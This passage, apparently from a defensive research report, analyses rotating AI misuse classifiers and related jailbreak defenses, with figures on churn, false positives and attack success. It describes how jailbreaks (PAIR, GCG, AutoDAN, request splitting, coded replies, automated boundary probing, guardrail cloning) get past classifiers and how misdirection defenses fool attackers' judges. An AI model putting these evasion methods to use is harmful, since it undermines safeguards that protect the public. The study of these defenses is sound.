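The first harm to ordinary users is any drop in average accuracy, which the definition of the Rashomon set limits to ε. If a company rotates evenly among its best model and 11 others that are each 1 percentage point less accurate, average accuracy falls by 0.92 points.

Overall accuracy is a poor measure for misuse classifiers because harmful requests are rare. With 100,000 harmless requests and 100 harmful ones, a classifier that allowed everything would be 99.9% accurate and would count as near-optimal. If one classifier has a 1% false positive rate, another that is 1 point less accurate could block twice as many harmless requests. A company should therefore set separate margins for false positives and missed attacks. If it adjusts every classifier's threshold to give the same false positive rate, the weaker ones will miss more attacks instead of blocking more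 harmless requests.

### Predictive churn

Predictive churn is the share of individual results that change when one model replaces another, even if average accuracy stays the same. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (Watson-Daniels, Calmon and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of replacing a 90% accurate model with a 91% accurate one. If the new model only corrects old mistakes, 1% of results change. If it corrects all the old mistakes but makes entirely new ones, 19% change. A company therefore can't infer churn from accuracy alone and has to measure it.

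Watson-Daniels and colleagues measured churn in small neural networks after the training data grew. Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues (2021), in *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*, trained image classifiers repeatedly on the same data. Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, repeatedly trained language models to detect toxic text, changing only the random seed, and kept those that performed about as well as a published model.

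| Study | Task | What changed | Share of results that differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhojanapalli and colleagues | CIFAR-10 images | Randomness in training | 5.7% |
| Bhojanapalli and colleagues | ImageNet images | Randomness in training | 15.2% |
| Gomez and colleagues | Toxic text, first type of model | Random seed | 8.3% |
| Gomez and colleagues | Toxic text, second type of model | Random seed | 6.9% |
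| Watson-Daniels and colleagues | Income, credit and mortgage records | Twice as much training data | 4.2% to 5.8% |
| Watson-Daniels and colleagues | Income, credit and mortgage records | About 5% more training data | 0.7% to 2.9% |

The toxic-text models most closely resemble misuse classifiers, but the researchers tested them on deliberately difficult text. The published model was 83% accurate on one collection and 58% to 68% accurate on three others. Most requests to an AI system, by contrast, are plainly harmless, and two classifiers that each block 1% of harmless requests can disagree on at most 2% of them.

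Retraining changes labels much more often on difficult inputs. On CIFAR-10, it changed the label of 2.6% of the images that a model had classified correctly and 54% of those it had misclassified. Some of these changes are hard to avoid. When Bhojanapalli and colleagues fixed the starting weights and the order of the data, tiny differences in how graphics processors carry out calculations still changed 3.7% of labels.

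Rewording a policy can also change results. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) tested language models that read a written policy and judge whether an AI agent's actions were safe. Rewriting the policy without changing its meaning flipped verdicts even on clear cases, at rates of 2.7% to 6.5% depending on the model. These rates exclude unreadable verdicts.

Developers can reduce churn by training two networks together and rewarding them for agreeing. Bhojanapalli and colleagues used this method to lower churn from 5.7% to 4.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 15.2% to 11.5% on ImageNet. Accuracy rose slightly, and training took twice as much computation. But networks trained to agree would probably also share more weaknesses, which would defeat the purpose of rotating them. Abdelnabi and Fritz made attacks transfer less between models without lowering accuracy on ordinary images, but their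 models could still have misclassified different ordinary images.

### How many people are ever blocked

Churn compares two models, but over a year of rotation a person may encounter many. Suppose each classifier has a false positive rate p, and someone sends the same harmless request once to each of n classifiers. If the classifiers all make the same mistakes, the chance of at least one block is simply p. If they make mistakes independently, it is

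1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With a 1% false positive rate and 12 rotations, the chance is 1% in the first case and 11.4% in the second. The expected number of blocks is 12 × 0.01 = 0.12 per request in both. For 10,000 such requests, each sent 12 times, the totals would be:

| | Classifiers err alike | Classifiers err independently |
|---|---|---|
| Never blocked | 9,900 | 8,864 |
| Blocked once | 0 | 1,074 |
| Blocked two to 11 times | 0 | 62 |
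| Blocked all 12 times | 100 | 0 |
| Total blocks | 1,200 | 1,200 |

Real classifiers fall somewhere between these extremes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for how often two models make the same mistake. If both have an error rate p and the correlation between their errors is ρ, both are wrong with probability

p² + ρp(1 − p).

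Researchers tested pairs of language models on whether statements were true, reading each model's verdicts from its internal activations. With one method, the average correlation was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families.

If two misuse classifiers each blocked 1% of harmless requests, and their decisions on those requests had a correlation of 0.3, both would block 0.31% of them. A user whose harmless request was blocked by one classifier would then have a 31% chance of being blocked by the next, compared with 1% if the classifiers were independent. Correlation matters more here than it did for Gorbett and colleagues, whose models made far more mistakes, which would often have overlapped by chance.

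The chance that a request is blocked at least once over 12 rotations can differ even when the correlation between pairs of classifiers is the same. Suppose that all 12 classifiers give the same verdict on 30% of requests and err independently on the rest. The chance of at least one block is then 8.3%. Suppose instead that each request has its own fixed chance of being blocked by each classifier, tiny for most requests and high for a few (a beta distribution). With the same correlation, the chance of at least one block is 4.6%. The lower figure seems more realistic, because a borderline request is likely to be at risk from every classifier.

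Gomez and colleagues also found that disagreement accumulates across models. Pairs of their 35 models of the first type disagreed on 8.3% of texts on average, but the 35 together were not unanimous on 34%. For 16 models of the second type, the figures were 6.9% and 24%. These counts include toxic texts as well as harmless ones. On the disputed texts, an average of about 86% of the models gave one verdict and 14% gave the other. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) warns that worst-case counts can make the problem look far more severe than it is, because models that differ in principle may still agree on most people.

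The number of people affected also depends on how similar each person's requests are to one another. Someone who sends 20 unrelated harmless requests, each with a 1% chance of being blocked, has an 18% chance of being blocked at least once even if the classifier never changes. Rotation makes the biggest difference to people who keep asking the same kind of question, such as security researchers whose work often resembles an attack.

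The risk also varies with the group a text attacks. In Gomez and colleagues' first set of models, 35% of texts attacking LGBTQ people received conflicting classifications, compared with about 30% of texts attacking women or men. Some texts on which all the human reviewers had agreed also received conflicting classifications, so ambiguous cases don't explain all of the conflict.

### Calibrating and reviewing each new model

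A company that rotates classifiers has to do its pre-release checks more often. To set a threshold, it needs a sample of harmless requests large enough to measure the false positive rate. Estimating a rate of 1% to within 0.1 percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 38,000 requests. Estimating a rate of 0.1% with the same relative precision takes about 380,000. The company can reuse the sample, but it has to run every new classifier on it and keep it representative of current traffic.

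An average rate doesn't show who is newly blocked. With the correlation of 0.3 assumed above, a new classifier would block about 260 of the 38,000 requests that its predecessor allowed, and allow about as many that its predecessor blocked. Over 12 rotations, reviewers would have some 3,200 newly blocked requests to examine for patterns, such as a classifier that had started to block a common question about household chemicals.

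Some of these changes are predictable. In Watson-Daniels and colleagues' standard networks, retrained versions of the old model already disagreed on 73% to 85% of the results that changed after a small data update, and on 47% to 68% of those that changed after a large one. *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning* (2026) found that training one extra model was enough to rank predictions by their risk of changing. On all eight datasets tested, most of them for chemistry research, this ranking worked better than one based on a single model's uncertainty. Reviewers could therefore start with the requests whose results are most likely to change, but they would still miss some changes.

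Building the pool also takes work. Gomez and colleagues trained 60 models and discarded nine for performing worse than the published models. A company would have to test every candidate against known attacks as well, because two classifiers with the same false positive rate can miss very different numbers of harmful requests.

### Whether spreading errors is fairer

In the 12-rotation example, the company can wrongly block the same 100 requests every time, or about 1,100 different requests, most of them only once. The total number of wrongful blocks is the same, so the choice depends partly on whether it is worse to concentrate errors or to spread them.

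The case for spreading errors across users draws on work about algorithmic monoculture, where many institutions make decisions with the same model. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) summarizes an argument by Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman that it is unfair to shut the same people out everywhere, even if the model is accurate overall. Someone wrongly rejected by one employer's model can apply elsewhere, but that doesn't help if every employer uses the same model. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) measures this concentration by dividing the share of people who fail under every model by the share expected if errors were independent. For the two misuse classifiers with a correlation of 0.3, the ratio would be about 31, so errors would remain heavily concentrated even with rotation.

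*Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (2024) makes a related argument based on the philosopher John Broome's work on lotteries. If several people have a claim to something and not all of them can have it, a lottery respects each claim by giving everyone a chance. The argument fits misuse classifiers less well, because answers to harmless requests aren't scarce. Blocking one chemistry student doesn't free up an answer for another, and both should get one.

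Gomez and colleagues object to arbitrariness itself. They compare a model whose decision depends on a random seed to a judge who flips a coin to decide whether to restrict someone's speech. In their view, a wrongful restriction is just as serious even if the same choice of model corrected an error elsewhere. By that standard, spreading errors across more users wrongs more people. But their objection applies equally to a company that trains one classifier with an arbitrary seed and keeps it. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) makes the same point about medicine, where relying on any single model leaves some patients' results to chance. Rotation makes the arbitrariness easier to see because a user may get different answers to the same question.

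Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that using one algorithm everywhere raises the risk of shutting people out. They also find that people's control over their results counts both for and against a single algorithm. A stable system is easier to learn, which helps people who want a better result but also those who want to game it. Likewise, when a misuse classifier stays fixed, a nurse can learn which wording gets an answer about overdoses, and an attacker can learn in the same way.

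*Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning* (2024) surveyed 357 online workers about decisions on which equally accurate models disagree. The workers disliked both choosing one model arbitrarily and randomizing between models, and preferred that a person decide. A company can't have a person review every blocked request before answering, but it could offer human review to users who appeal.

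Spreading errors across users seems fairer if one refusal is a minor nuisance and repeated refusals make the service useless to someone, but less fair if a single unexpected refusal is enough to cause harm, for example to a hospital relying on the system at that moment. If users can appeal, that somewhat favors a fixed classifier, because a consistent error is easier to demonstrate and the company has to correct it only once. A company that rotates classifiers would have to add each successful appeal to the tests for every later classifier, or the same person could be blocked again after the next change.

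## Language models: changing the settings and the replies

A company can also change the language model behind its misuse classifier and leave the classifier as it is. Two early proposals applied moving-target defense this way. One picks among several language models at random, and the other varies a single model's text-generation settings. Newer defenses instead replace the refusal with a reply that only looks like an answer. All of them target jailbreaks, prompts designed to get help that a model would normally refuse.

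### Choosing among eight chatbots

Chen, Paliwal and Yan (2023), in *Jailbreaker in Jail*, proposed sending every request to eight chatbots, including ChatGPT, Google Bard and several versions of Meta's Llama 2. A program gives each answer the score

quality − α × toxicity,

where α sets how much toxicity counts. Quality is low if the answer is a refusal or doesn't fit the question. The system discards answers that score below a threshold and picks one of the rest at random.

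The researchers report that this reduced attack success from 37.5% to 0%, but they tested only four prompts. Three asked for a plan to destroy humanity and added garbled text, and the fourth hid its request in a word game. The 37.5% is the success rate for the word game alone, which got harmful answers from three of the eight chatbots. Two of the other prompts worked on one chatbot each, and the last worked on none. Across all 32 combinations of prompt and chatbot, the success rate was 16%.

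The random choice probably contributed nothing to this result. Always returning the highest-scoring answer would also have reduced attack success to zero with the filter in place. Random choice without the filter would have returned a harmful answer to the word game 37.5% of the time.

Chen and colleagues didn't test an attacker who adapted to the system. Such an attacker would need a prompt that gets at least one chatbot to give a harmful answer that the filter accepts. That might not be hard, because the filter's toxicity score comes from Perspective, a tool built to detect abusive comments, which may give a low score to calmly worded instructions for something dangerous.

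They didn't test harmless requests either. Ordinary users would sometimes get an answer from one of the weaker chatbots, and the company would have to run eight models for every question.

### FlexLLM and its decoding settings

Chen, Guo and Yan (2024), in *FlexLLM*, designed a cheaper defense that needs only one model. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives each possible next token a probability and then draws one. FlexLLM varies four settings that control this process:

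- The temperature makes the draw more or less predictable. If two tokens have probabilities of 80% and 20% at a temperature of 1, lowering it to 0.5 changes them to 94% and 6%.
- Top-k limits the draw to the k most likely tokens.
- Top-p limits it to the smallest group of tokens whose combined probability exceeds p.
- The token limit sets the maximum length of the reply.

FlexLLM also varies the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each request. ChatGPT rewords these instructions, and the defender keeps the versions that resist attacks best.

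A jailbreak often works by getting the model to begin its reply with a phrase such as "Here is", after which it tends to continue with the harmful answer. Changing the settings may make a different beginning more likely. In one example, the same attack produced "Here's" under one group of settings and "However, I'm unable" under another. A single pair of replies is weak evidence, because a model that draws tokens at random can give both under the same settings.

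To choose the settings, the defender tries nearly 4,000 combinations on harmful requests from AdvBench, a public test collection. Each combination gets the weight

1 / (number of refusals + 1),

and FlexLLM uses these weights to pick a combination at random for each request, after adding some similar ones. This seems backwards. A combination that never led to a refusal is ten times as likely to be chosen as one that led to nine, although the defense is supposed to make the model refuse. The published algorithm may contain a mistake, since elsewhere the researchers describe favoring the safer settings.

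### What FlexLLM achieved

The researchers tested five small open models on an earlier study's jailbreak prompts, which were made from 50 harmful requests. The table shows attack success on the most vulnerable of the five, Dolphin, a version of Llama 2 without the usual safety training.

| Attack | No defense | One fixed combination | Random combinations | FlexLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 56% | 64% | 66% | 32% |
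| AutoDAN | 26% | 30% | 36% | 10% |
| GCG | 38% | 52% | 48% | 16% |
| DeepInception | 10% | 56% | 46% | 0% |
| Average | 32.5% | 50.5% | 49% | 14.5% |

The paper's headline result is a drop in DeepInception's success rate from 74% with another defense to 0% with FlexLLM. The other defense had made DeepInception more successful, since the attack worked 10% of the time with no defense. On Vicuna, another of the five models, FlexLLM lowered the average attack success rate from 8.5% to 2.5%. Every attack failed on two of the models even without FlexLLM.

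Picking combinations of settings at random did about as well as keeping one combination fixed, so changing the settings gave little protection by itself. FlexLLM's advantage must come from how it selects the combinations or from the reworded system prompts.

The figures in the "no defense" column also depend on the attacker having found the decoding settings under which Dolphin is weakest. Without that advantage, the same attacks succeeded 20% of the time on average, much closer to FlexLLM's 14.5%. Chen and colleagues list identical figures for FlexLLM against both kinds of attacker but assign them to different attacks in different tables, so the results for individual attacks are unreliable.

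The FlexLLM paper's test of an adaptive attacker shows very little. The attacker tells the model not to say "I'm sorry", the phrase that FlexLLM uses to recognize refusals during setup. The paper reports no successes for GCG or AutoDAN on Llama 2, but neither attack had succeeded on that model even without a defense. The paper also doesn't test an attacker who resends the same prompt until it works.

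The effect on ordinary answers is also unclear. The researchers measured quality only on Vicuna and only by perplexity, which is low when another language model finds the text predictable. FlexLLM's output was good by this measure, but a fluent answer can score well and still be wrong. The token limit could be a more obvious problem. Two of its five values are 50 and 100 tokens, or roughly 40 and 75 words, so a detailed explanation might stop partway through. The researchers acknowledge that varying the settings may make the model less consistent for users.

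Both proposals used models that are now far out of date, and neither was tested against a serious adaptive attacker. Adaptive attackers have since defeated language-model defenses that had seemed strong on fixed tests (*A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, 2026).

### Replies that mislead an automated judge

Many adaptive attacks on language models are now automated. One model writes a prompt, a second model (the judge) scores the reply, and the first uses the score to write a better prompt. The judge can easily recognize a refusal, so the attacker gets a reliable signal after every attempt. Misdirection replaces the refusal with a harmless reply that the judge may score as a success. This interferes with the attacker's search without moving the decision boundary, as do the misleading scores that some image classifiers return.

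Zhao, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Proactive Defense Against LLM Jailbreak*, built ProAct, which gives a fake answer whenever the model refuses a request. A second model writes the fake from a short summary of the request, and a third checks whether it looks harmful enough to be convincing. Some of the fakes are strings of code or emoji that seem to hide dangerous instructions but don't. ProAct lowered attack success by an average of 11 to 61 percentage points, depending on the model it protected. Results varied widely against X-Teaming, an attack spread over several turns of conversation. On one set of harmful requests, its success fell from 100% to 9% for one model but only from 99% to 64% for another.

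Soosahabi and Namsani (2026), in *Analyzing Defensive Misdirection Against Model-Guided Automated Attacks on Agentic AI Systems*, worked out how much this kind of defense can achieve in theory. Their analysis uses these quantities:

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| q | Chance that the model would give a harmful reply if it had no defense | 100% |
| α_D | Share of harmless replies that the defense flags | Not needed when q is 100% |
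| β_D | Share of harmful replies that the defense misses | 5% |
| α_A | Share of harmless replies, apart from fakes, that the attacker's judge accepts | Not needed when q is 100% |
| β_A | Share of harmful replies that the judge fails to recognize | 3% |
| γ_A | Share of fake replies that the judge accepts | 71% |
| N | Number of attempts | Unlimited |
| K | Number of accepted replies that the attacker checks by hand | 1 |

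Setting q to 100% is the worst case for the defender, because every prompt would work if the defense missed it. With ordinary blocking, the attacker gets a harmful reply and recognizes it with probability β_D(1 − β_A), or 4.85%, on each attempt. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − β_D(1 − β_A))ᴺ.

The chance that at least one attempt gets through is 39% after ten attempts and more than 99% after 100. It approaches certainty as long as the chance for each attempt doesn't fall toward zero, which it might if the defense caught every version of a particular request.

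With misdirection, the judge also accepts fake replies, with probability γ_A(1 − β_D), or 67.45%, on each attempt. It therefore accepts something 72.3% of the time, but the accepted reply is genuine in only 4.85 of those 72.3 cases, or 6.7%. An attacker who checks one accepted reply has a 6.7% chance of success, however many attempts the program makes. For K checks, the limit is

1 − (1 − 0.067)ᴷ,

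which is 29% for five checks. An attacker willing to check 34 replies could still reach 90%. Misdirection therefore makes the attacker spend time on checking, but it doesn't stop someone who can check quickly.

How well the defense suits a kind of misuse depends partly on how easily attackers can check the replies. Someone who wants code to break into a computer can often test it by running it, and the analysis excludes attackers who can easily test every result. A non-expert seeking help with a biological weapon might be unable to quickly tell a real answer from a fake one.

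### Tests against attackers, including one who knew

Soosahabi and Namsani build each fake reply from a cooperative opening, a middle of about 200 words, and a follow-up question. A model writes the middle by expanding the shuffled words of the request into coherent text. Six automated judges accepted between 43% and 98% of these replies on average. The researchers also tried having the fakes written directly by a model that had been altered to remove its refusals, but some of its replies were genuinely harmful.

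They then ran three automated attacks on two models, using 50 harmful requests from AdvBench. The same classifier protected both models and either blocked harmful replies or replaced them with fakes. Misdirection lowered PAIR's confirmed success rate from 10% to zero on both models, and AutoDAN-Turbo's from 6% and 16% to zero. GPTFuzz's fell from 20% on both models to zero on one and 2% on the other. Against one model, GPTFuzz reported success on 48 of the 50 requests, but none of those successes was real. These programs stop once their judge rates a reply as successful, but a person who noticed that the answer was useless could restart them.

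The researchers also tested a version of PAIR adapted to the defense. They warned its judge about cooperative but useless replies, and required two of three repeated replies to pass before PAIR could report success. PAIR then succeeded on two of the 50 requests, compared with five under blocking. The judge still accepted useless replies for 35 requests. Misdirection therefore seems to help somewhat even against an attacker who expects it, but a difference of three requests is too small to show how much.

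Combining several judges could help an attacker more. The table shows how the limits change as the attacker makes six judges stricter, assuming the defense misses 5% of harmful replies.

| Rule for accepting a reply | Fakes accepted | Harmful replies missed | Limit with one check | Limit with five checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three of six judges score it above 0.7 | 71% | 3% | 6.7% | 29.3% |
| Four of six score it above 0.8 | 16% | 12% | 22.5% | 72.0% |
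| Four of six score it above 0.9 | 8% | 18% | 35.0% | 88.4% |

Stricter judges also reject more of the attacker's real successes, but in these cases the tradeoff favors the attacker. If the defense missed only 1% of harmful replies, the last row's limits would fall to 9.4% and 38.9%, so the classifier's accuracy matters even with misdirection. All the judges were models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be harder to fool.

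Safety researchers use the same kind of judge to test models, so misleading replies can distort their results as well. In *Training with Honeypots*, Simko, Pandey and colleagues (2026) found that common judges often rate useless replies as harmful. They trained models to prefer such replies over dangerous ones when the models' defenses fail, while still discouraging both. They warn that encouraging models to fool judges raises unresolved safety concerns, including the risk of new weaknesses.

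### Harmless users who get a fake answer

Blocking and misdirection respond to the same alarms, so they have the same false positive rate. Misdirection gives a fake answer to every harmless request that blocking would have refused.

For the person asking, a fake answer can be worse than a refusal. A nurse whose question about an overdose is refused knows to reword it, appeal or look elsewhere. With misdirection, the nurse would get a friendly, fluent reply made from the shuffled words of the question. Without knowing that the question had been blocked, the nurse couldn't appeal, and might waste time on the reply or believe something false.

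Soosahabi and Namsani did not study these effects. They suggest that misdirection may best suit exchanges between AI agents, where no person would be confused, and accept that human users may sometimes need a clear refusal. They also suggest that a separate program could choose between refusing and misleading, based on the system's confidence that it has detected an attack. Zhao and colleagues report that ProAct did not change models' scores on a standard instruction-following test. But ProAct acts only when a model refuses, so a test made of requests that models normally answer would show little about its effect on people who are wrongly refused.

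Other designs try to give these people something useful. *Active Honeypot Guardrail System* (2025) keeps the reply on topic but removes details that someone could act on. *HoneyRoute* (Jin, 2026) sends suspected attackers to a decoy model. When the decoy was a similar model from the same family, its replies agreed with the real model's on 92.9% of harmless requests. A simpler decoy that added a fake password or similar bait to every reply agreed on only 7.6%, but this rose to 88.9% when it disguised the bait and used it only on suspicious requests. These figures don't measure how much the decoy could actually help an attacker.

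Security researchers were again the most affected. Jin's system initially sent 30% of legitimate security research requests to the decoy, and retraining it on its mistakes reduced this to 3.3%.

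## Deployed misuse classifiers at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI both run misuse classifiers on services open to the public. Anthropic has published refusal rates and compute use for several versions of its classifiers, which makes it possible to estimate how rotation would affect both on a real service.

### The first Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic trained its first Constitutional Classifiers on examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, which it calls a constitution. The constitution for chemical weapons permits explaining high-school chemistry and forbids explaining how to purify restricted chemicals. A language model writes example requests and replies for each category, and automated steps then translate and reword them and add known jailbreak techniques. To cover a new danger, Anthropic can edit the constitution and generate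 new training data. It could therefore make new classifiers for a rotation fairly easily, but those trained from the same constitution would share its gaps.

The table shows what Sharma and colleagues found for the version they considered practical to deploy.

| Measure | Result | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak attempts refused | Over 95%, compared with 14% without classifiers | Automated tests with jailbreaks kept out of training |
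| Refusals | 0.38 percentage points more | Real traffic on Claude.ai |
| Computing cost | 23.7% more | Comparison with running the model alone |

According to NeuronFeed's *Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers block 95% of AI jailbreak attempts*, the 0.38-point increase in refusals came from a sample of 5,000 conversations and was not statistically significant. The increase amounts to only 19 conversations. If it wasn't significant, its margin of error was at least 0.38 points, so the true increase could have been anywhere from zero to 0.76 points or more.

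In the best-known test of robustness, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack the prototype that refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. They offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a technique that works on most dangerous questions in a field. In more than 3,000 hours, nobody got answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail that an unprotected model would give. The version with few refusals was a different system, so the test doesn't show that it was equally robust. Anthropic later reported that participants in a bounty program had found one universal jailbreak.

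One attack on the prototype seemed to succeed because of a software fault that let the system send up to 128 more tokens of a reply after the classifier flagged it. A company that rotated its classifiers would have to check after each change that the system stops the replies the new classifier flags.

### The two-stage successor

Attackers got past the first design by splitting a request into harmless-looking pieces or by having the model reply in coded language. These disguises also made the model less capable. Two of them lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a difficult science test from 74% to 32% with one and 49% with the other. So if a new classifier forces attackers to use heavier disguises, they may get worse answers even when they get past it.

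*Constitutional Classifiers++* compares four systems. In this table, a serious vulnerability is an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions.

| System | Computing cost (oldest = 100) | Real requests refused | Serious vulnerabilities | Testers' attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for request and reply | 100 | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
| One classifier that reads both | 150 | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
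| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

In the newest system, the probe sends about 5.5% of requests to the larger classifier. The system then combines the two scores, giving the probe a weight of 55% and the classifier 45%, and refuses 50 out of every 100,000 requests overall. The probe can be oversensitive because flagging a request only sends it to the larger classifier.

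An Anthropic classifier flagged 0.05% of requests in a shadow deployment, in which a classifier runs on live traffic without acting on the results. The test covered Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. The 0.05% includes any flagged requests that were actually harmful, so the false positive rate was probably slightly lower.

Anthropic describes this as an 87% drop from the first system's 0.38%. That comparison is shaky because the older figure came from a small sample of conversations, and one conversation can contain many requests. The drop is about a third when measured from the 0.073% that the table gives for the older design. The newest system refused more requests than the two before it.

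The 3.5 in the table is the cost of the new safeguards as a percentage of the cost of the oldest ones, not of the cost of running the model. If the oldest safeguards added 23.7% to the cost of running the model, the new ones would add about 0.8%. This is consistent with Anthropic's estimate of roughly 1% for Claude Opus 4.0 traffic.

The newest system had the lowest rate of serious vulnerabilities, but testers found only one in 198,000 attempts. If the system had been only as robust as the oldest one, they would have found 3.7 on average in that many attempts, with a 12% chance of finding one or none. The systems also protected different models, and the questions and rewards changed between tests. Such programs can also miss universal jailbreaks. Participants found none against the system with a small and a larger classifier, but experts working outside the program did, with considerable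 effort and automated tools.

### OpenAI's topic filter

OpenAI's system also has two stages. *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes the first as a fast classifier that detects whether a conversation is about biology, and the second as a more compute-intensive classifier that examines only the conversations that are. Anthropic's first stage checks for signs of misuse rather than for a topic.

In both designs, content that the first stage does not flag never reaches the second. Rotating only the second-stage classifier would therefore do nothing against an attacker who has learned to avoid the first stage. Anthropic could rotate its probes more easily than its larger classifiers. Each probe reads the activations of one particular model, so Anthropic already has to train a new probe for each model it protects. Part of the decision boundary therefore changes with every new model, whether or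 not Anthropic intends this as a defense.

### Replacing a classifier after an attack

In June 2026, Anthropic replaced a classifier in response to a specific attack and described the effect on users. It had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9, together with Claude Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, for vetted organizations. Researchers at Amazon found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities that its classifiers should have stopped it from discussing. After learning of their report, the US government placed export controls on both models on June 12, and Anthropic suspended access.

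Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that a retrained classifier blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, but also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. The company announced the new classifier 18 days after the controls began, which is fast for a response to an attack but long enough for an attacker to use a working technique many times.

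The 99% figure applies to one technique that Anthropic already knew about and trained against. It doesn't measure how well the new classifier would do against an attacker who probed it from scratch. Anthropic also considered the original bypass minor, because several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities.

Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless and calls this a safety margin. An attacker who gets only slightly past the boundary reaches material in the margin, such as routine security work, rather than the most dangerous help. Anthropic made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

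If two classifiers differ only in where their boundaries fall within the margin, rotating between them mostly changes which harmless requests get through. Rotation would affect dangerous requests only if the classifiers classified those differently too.

When Fable 5's classifiers block a request, the system notifies the user and sends the request to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model. After a false positive, the user therefore often gets a weaker answer rather than none. This makes unpredictable blocks less harmful than outright refusals would be, although someone who chose Fable 5 for a difficult task might still find the weaker answer useless.

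### Loosening the classifiers again

Anthropic spent the following months reducing false positives. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% in August but still barred work such as virology and toxicology, which can serve both research and weapons. A diagram in Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* shows a smaller area of harmless content on the blocked side of the boundary after the change.

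Fable 5.1 followed in September. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that some users could expect roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. The founder of a company that routes requests between AI models told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. False positives can therefore drive customers away as well as inconvenience users.

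These are relative reductions, so they don't give a false positive rate without a starting figure. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 similarly reports that the model's classifiers produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch but are still more likely to trigger than those on Claude Opus 5. Anthropic kept a wide safety margin because Fable 5.1 is better at cyberattacks. The 0.05% measured on Sonnet 4.5 may therefore be too low for the Fable models, whose classifiers also cover cybersecurity.

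In November, Anthropic kept strong safeguards on Fable 5.2 in both fields. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that organizations doing beneficial biomedical or security research can apply for access to Mythos. These programs help the people most likely to send borderline requests, but only after the company has approved their applications.

Anthropic made these changes to stop a known attack, reduce false positives or suit a new model, so none of them was a rotation in the sense used here.

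Anthropic has nevertheless described the problem that rotation is supposed to solve. It launched Fable 5 with some safeguards that users couldn't see, then apologized and made them visible. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes a company statement explaining that attackers can probe visible safeguards, so these have to be more robust and will cause more false positives. If rotation made probing less useful, a company might keep its safeguards visible and still use a smaller safety margin. Harmless users would then benefit overall, even if their results varied more. Nobody has published a test of this.

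### Choosing at random between two classifiers

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, used automated probing to beat classifiers at both Anthropic and OpenAI. The probing took hundreds of thousands of queries and raised many flags (UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*).

Anthropic reproduced the attack and looked for defenses. In a preliminary analysis, it found that choosing at random between two similarly trained classifiers may make the system more robust, even though the attack can beat either one alone. This is the most direct evidence on whether moving a misuse classifier's boundary helps, because Anthropic deploys such classifiers and the attack defeated them when they stayed fixed.

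This finding is weak evidence. Anthropic published no figures, so the attack may have failed completely or merely needed a few more queries. It also didn't report a false positive rate or say whether the attacker adapted to the random choice. The tests didn't cover highly random classifiers, such as those drawn from a large pool or given a lot of added noise.

Choosing between the classifiers at random could have helped in two ways. Attacks might have transferred poorly, so that an input tuned to one classifier failed on the other. Or the changing verdicts might have misled the attacker's search, as noise does with image classifiers. Poor transfer would limit the attacker even after a successful search, while noise mainly makes the search longer. The second explanation seems at least as likely, because similar training would normally make the classifiers share weaknesses.

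According to the same analysis, classifiers based on probes may resist this kind of attack better than those that read text, and training on successful attacks may help a classifier catch new ones. Neither defense makes a user's results vary from one attempt to the next, so to justify choosing at random, a company would need to show that it adds protection beyond what these two provide.

Yao, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-Engineering Attack*, also recommend moving the boundary. They trained a small model to imitate the safety behavior of ChatGPT and two Chinese AI systems, DeepSeek and Qwen3. The copies matched the originals on more than 90% of a multiple-choice test of values, but their replies to jailbreak prompts were less safe. An automated judge gave ChatGPT's replies to these prompts an average toxicity score of 0.025 and its copy's replies 0.201.

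Yao and colleagues suggest three countermeasures, one of which is to change the safety policy over time so that an attacker can't arrive at an accurate copy, but they didn't test it. A company also has limited freedom to change its policy, because instructions for making a nerve agent are always dangerous. It can change how its classifier recognizes such instructions and how it treats borderline requests, but most of what an attacker had learned about the general policy would still apply.

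### The cost of twelve rotations to harmless users

Anthropic's 0.05% gives a rough idea of what monthly rotation would cost ordinary users. Suppose that each of 12 classifiers blocks 0.05% of harmless requests, and that someone sends the same harmless request once to each. By the formula for repeated requests, the chance of at least one block is 0.05% if the classifiers all make the same mistakes, and

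1 − (1 − 0.0005)¹² = 0.6%

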